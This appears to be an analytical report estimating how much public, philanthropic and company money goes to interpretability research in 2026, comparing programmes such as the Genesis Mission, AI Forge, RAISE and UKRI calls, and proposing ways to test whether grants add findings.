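Proponents of a science of AI say that explaining models gets too little money. Part of this claim is easy to check, because large programmes publish their aims and often their budgets. Each programme can be sorted into building AI, using it in science or explaining it, according to what its funder would count as success. This sorting can miss some work on explaining models, because published aims show only what a funder intends. For example, a biologist with an AI-for-science grant may well spend a month working out why the model fails.

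### The largest American programmes

The largest sum goes to the Genesis Mission, which the US government launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes 18 challenges for more than 15 federal agencies, none of them about how AI models work. The challenges range from finding the causes of chronic disease to designing parts for nuclear weapons.

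It is unclear what the $5 billion covers. Skinner (2026) reports that the Department of Energy will divide up to that amount among 278 awards, but the White House also counts datasets and research facilities from across the government and does not specify a period. The Department of Energy (2026) reports at least $800 million more in commitments from partners.

Some of the money may not be new. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. He also said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, but Kovac does not say by how much. Lawmakers asked him about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the government had held up. If Genesis takes a fixed sum from a shrinking budget, less will be left for everything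 else those agencies fund, including research on how AI works.

NSF invests more than $700 million a year in AI, according to its web page *Super Intelligence*, which uses the term that an executive order of September 2026 requires in place of "AI". The money pays for fundamental AI research, the use of AI for discovery in every field of science and engineering, and studies of AI's effects on the economy and society. The page does not break down the total among these three uses. Even the share for fundamental research would not show how much goes to studying how AI models work, because fundamental research includes both inventing new training methods and explaining existing ones.

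### What followed from the US plan for interpretability

AI Forge is the DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness that the US AI Action Plan recommended. In January 2026 its organisers met eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies to agree on the main problems. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a report published in June, invites universities to work on these problems and promises them access to frontier models and the computing power to run them.

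DARPA argues that the problems are "underfunded and under-explored" because solving them brings companies no immediate profit. The agency is making the case for a programme it funds, so its claim is weak evidence of a funding shortage.

The June report sets five interpretability challenges. One is to find which mechanisms inside a model cause a decision, and another is to trace the failures of AI agents without access to their internals. The fifth is to judge the work of AI systems that do scientific research, which fits better under the use of AI in science. The second-round agenda, in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, moves this challenge to a new research area called AI assurance. It has two interpretability challenges, to predict failures and to establish what caused them. Someone who wants to study why induction heads form would have to present the work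 as a step towards one of these.

Matthew Marge, who manages the programme at DARPA, wrote in a letter reproduced in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* that projects would last up to a year and cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more. *About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, which runs the programme's platform, gives a first-round cap of $1.5 million per project, with computing budgeted separately. Each university may submit only one proposal per round, so a university with strong groups in both interpretability and security has to choose between them. Winners should release their results under permissive open-source licences.

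The same site listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. DARPA's *AI Forge* web page gives no total budget. If every project received the first-round maximum, DARPA would have to fund about 33 projects to match 1% of the Genesis Mission's $5 billion, and only some of those projects would be on interpretability.

DARPA's partner in this work, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, may also be short of money. Kratsios says in GovCIO Media's *White House Lays Out ‘Golden Age’ AI Vision for American Science* that the institute's work on evaluating AI would benefit from more resources, because AI experts are hard to recruit into government.

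### European and British programmes

The European Commission has set aside €108 million for the 2026–27 pilot of RAISE, its virtual institute for AI and science. Most of this seems to be for using AI in science. Welcomeurope's *HORIZON EUROPE* lists €27.8 million for networks of laboratories that apply AI in particular fields, and Welcomeurope lists another €30 million for training doctoral students. *Automated Scientific Discovery (RAISE pilot)*, from the Hungarian research office NKFIH, describes three projects of €10 million each to automate laboratories. These calls total €87.8 million, or 81% of the pilot's budget.

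The budget for the "science for AI" call is harder to find. If it comes out of the same €108 million, and not another part of the Commission's research budget, subtraction puts it at about €20 million at most. Science|Business' *Horizon calls in 2026-27 lay groundwork for new AI in science strategy* reports that a draft gave nearly €100 million to five other AI topics, which may leave closer to €10 million.

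In its *Apply AI* call, the European Commission asks leading institutes to form a network that will push "the frontier of the domain" and strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty. The call's main purpose is best described as building AI. The Commission also wants to develop "basic science in AI", so a project to explain existing models might qualify, but the Commission does not ask for one.

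Despite its name, the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab is one of two new British laboratories that will build AI. The two laboratories will share up to £60 million, starting with about £8 million each. UKRI planned to release the rest only after an assessment in autumn 2026.

The clearest public commitment to explaining AI is a smaller British funding call, UKRI's *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)*. It offers up to £10 million over two years for "a step change in the explainability of future AI systems" and lists mechanistic interpretability among the suitable subjects. UKRI will pay up to £482,000 per project, enough for about 20 projects at that maximum. Applications closed in October 2026, and the projects start in February 2027.

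*£60m investment backs next generation of UK AI research*, published by SES, a group of English universities, reports that UKRI plans to spend more than £1.6 billion on AI over four years. Funding for the explainable AI call is about 0.6% of that, though UKRI describes the call as a pilot and hopes to run more on other new priorities in AI.

The call's rules also exclude some of the work that proponents want funded. UKRI wants speculative, high-risk ideas and will not pay for incremental work, doctoral students or the continuation of existing projects. A team that wanted to retrain a model with ten more seeds, or keep a catalogue of findings up to date for a decade, would probably need another funder.

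### Philanthropic and safety grants

The Simons Foundation, a New York philanthropy that supports basic science, funds the purest example of research to explain AI. Its Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation studies how data, the learning process and a network's design combine to produce abilities such as reasoning. The foundation gives such collaborations up to $2 million a year for four years and may extend them for three more. EPFL, a participating Swiss university, says the project was due to start in September 2025 with 17 lead researchers. Split evenly, the money comes to less than $120,000 a year each, including overheads, which might pay for one junior researcher per group but not for training large models.

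Only some AI safety grants fund research on how models work. Schmidt Sciences features 47 projects under its programme on trustworthy AI but does not give their total cost. Some are clearly meant to explain models, such as one on why an attack designed for one model also works on others. Others are meant to produce defences or benchmarks, and one is on formally verifying software.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. It started in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to about £27 million by February 2026, partly with money from OpenAI. In February 2025, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, announced that it planned to grant about $40 million for technical safety research over five months. Both funders support interpretability research, but also methods that test or restrain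 a model without explaining how it works.

### The programmes sorted by purpose

| Programme and funder | Sum and period | Stated purpose | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, White House | Over $5 billion, no period given | To "harness AI for scientific discovery" | Using AI in science |
| AI research, NSF | Over $700 million a year | Fundamental AI research, discovery with AI, and AI's effects on society | Mixed |
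| AI Forge, DARPA | No total given | Interpretability, control and robustness for national security | Partly explaining AI |
| RAISE calls for AI in science, European Commission | About €88 million, 2026–27 | "Uptake of AI for scientific progress across disciplines" | Using AI in science |
| RAISE "science for AI" call, European Commission | Perhaps €10–20 million, no period given | "Pushing the frontier of the domain" | Building AI |
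| Two AI laboratories, UKRI | Up to £60 million, no period given | To "develop next generation artificial intelligence (AI) systems" | Building AI |
| Explainable AI call, UKRI | Up to £10 million over two years | "A step change in the explainability of future AI systems" | Explaining AI |
| Physics of learning, Simons Foundation | Up to $8 million over four years | To understand how data, learning and network design interact | Explaining AI |
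| Trustworthy AI, Schmidt Sciences | No total given | To "understand, predict, and control risks from frontier AI systems" | Partly explaining AI |
| AI Interpretability, Schmidt Sciences | No total given | "Building the tools to better understand large language models" | Explaining AI |
| Alignment Project, UK AI Security Institute | About £27 million, no period given | To make AI systems behave as intended | Partly explaining AI |
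| Technical safety grants, Coefficient Giving | About $40 million over five months in 2025 | To reduce the risks of advanced AI | Partly explaining AI |

Only two of the programmes that clearly aim to explain AI have published totals, which together come to about $21 million at $1.30 to the pound. The Genesis Mission's budget is more than 200 times as large, so small errors in how the programmes were sorted would not change the overall picture. But the table leaves out ordinary research grants, and the mixed programmes could include more money for explaining AI than all the dedicated ones combined.

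### How one mixed programme changes the total

NSF has committed $75 million, and the chipmaker Nvidia $77 million, to Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, which made Olmo 3. Its name suggests that it belongs under using AI in science, but it would belong under building AI if it produces new models. If those models are released with their training data and checkpoints, as Olmo 3 was, they will also be among the best models to study for people who want to explain AI.

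Adding NSF's $9 million grant for NDIF, the shared service for experiments on open models, brings the $21 million to $30 million. If a share $s$ of NSF's OMAI money counts as explaining AI, the total in millions of dollars is

$$30 + 75s$$

The total is $105 million if all of OMAI is counted, as a sceptic who thinks the field already has enough money might do, and $30 million if none of it is, as an advocate might prefer. A fair figure would be $55 million if a third of the use of OMAI's models turned out to be for research on how AI works. Nobody can know that share until researchers have used the models for a while.

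The rest of NSF's spending matters even more, because 1% of its AI budget is $7 million a year. If 5% went to explaining AI, NSF would spend $35 million on it in one year, more than the whole $30 million. NSF publishes summaries of its awards, so two people could independently classify a random sample by whether each award funds work on explaining AI, then check how often they agree. This would do more to settle the argument about public funding than comparing programme titles again.

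### What companies spend

Public and philanthropic budgets cover only part of the spending, because the companies that build frontier models also study them. The leading developers do not report their interpretability spending separately, so outsiders have to estimate it by multiplying a guess at the number of researchers by a guess at the cost of each.

Suppose a company has between 40 and 100 people working on interpretability, and each costs between $500,000 and $2 million a year in pay and computing. It then spends somewhere between

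$$40 \times \$0.5 \text{ million} = \$20 \text{ million}$$

and

$$100 \times \$2 \text{ million} = \$200 \text{ million}$$

a year. These inputs are only illustrative, but an outsider would struggle to narrow them much, and the answer varies by a factor of ten. Spending on safety as a whole is even harder to estimate. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer and also makes it easier to sell, so a company can count the cost as safety research or as product development.

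A company's promises are not reliable evidence of what it spends. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the team never received it.

Spending figures for AI as a whole are large, but they do not measure research spending. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors to expect combined capital spending of roughly $500 billion that year. Much of this was for AI data centres and the chips in them, and Amazon's share also included warehouses.

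Even such poor estimates support two rough conclusions. First, companies probably pay for much of the world's interpretability research. The UK call and the Simons collaboration together provide at most about $8.5 million a year, less than half of the low estimate for a single company. Second, explaining AI gets a tiny share of the industry's money. Even if all companies together spent $1 billion a year on it, five times the high estimate for one company, that would be only 0.2% of the $500 billion.

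A tiny share of the money may still be enough, because data centres are expensive, while a good theory may need only a few people and a modest amount of computing. A high rejection rate doesn't prove that a programme has too little money either, since even the best-funded programme rejected most of its applications. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that this programme, the Genesis Mission, chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, a success rate of under 6%.

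Better evidence of underfunding would be unfunded proposals for explaining AI that reviewers rated as highly as funded proposals in other fields. UKRI and DARPA could publish figures on such proposals without naming the applicants.

### Whether grants add anything

Even if research on explaining AI is underfunded, more grants help only if they pay for work that would not otherwise happen. NDIF shows how hard this is to judge. Anthropic already had a similar internal system, so the idea was not completely new, but the NSF grant paid for a free service for outsiders, which no company had an obvious reason to provide.

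Olmo 3 is a similar case, since its published checkpoints let an outsider test it for reward-seeking. But the Allen Institute was releasing fully open models before it received the OMAI award, and might have kept doing so with other funding.

Funders can also choose subjects that companies neglect. A researcher at IAPS, a policy institute, welcomed the US plan but wanted its programmes to cover more such subjects, including what happens when several AI systems interact. At least five of the projects that Schmidt Sciences features study these interactions. But a neglected subject can quickly become popular, especially now that companies sell products in which many agents work together.

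AI Forge is a harder case because companies helped to choose its research problems. The companies know where their models fail, so their advice should make the research more useful. But they may also have recommended problems they already planned to work on. DARPA wants the programme to reduce the risk of this research until companies are willing to invest in it. If that happens, it will be hard to tell whether the grants led the companies to invest or merely paid for the early stages of work they had already planned.

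UKRI requires applicants to explain why other funding routes cannot support their project. This could stop researchers from using the call for work that an ordinary public grant would cover, but it doesn't test whether a company would have done the same research. Applicants also have an incentive to say that nobody else will fund their work.

A better test would compare projects that narrowly won a grant with projects that narrowly missed one. Suppose UKRI funds 20 teams and follows the next 20 on its list. Three years later, 14 of the funded teams have produced a finding that others could reproduce, but so have eight of the rejected teams, which got money elsewhere. The grants then added about six findings. If the programme cost £10 million, each added finding cost about £1.7 million, compared with £0.7 million if all 14 findings were credited to the grants.

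A gap of this size between two groups of 20 could still be due to luck, so funders would need to combine results from several rounds. AI Forge expects to open a new round about every six months, which would help. But it also lets rejected teams apply again, so a team that failed in one round and won in the next would belong to both groups.

This comparison would show what the applicants would have done without a grant, but not what companies would have done. Before the funder announces its awards, an independent body could ask companies for a confidential list of the interpretability projects they plan for the next two years. It could later check how many of the publicly funded findings matched projects on those lists. Companies might refuse, and their plans change quickly. A simpler check would be to count how often a company publishes the same finding soon afterwards, though this would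 miss findings that companies don't publish.

UKRI could start the first comparison almost immediately. Its projects do not begin until February 2027, so it could decide in advance which rejected teams to follow and what would count as a useful finding.
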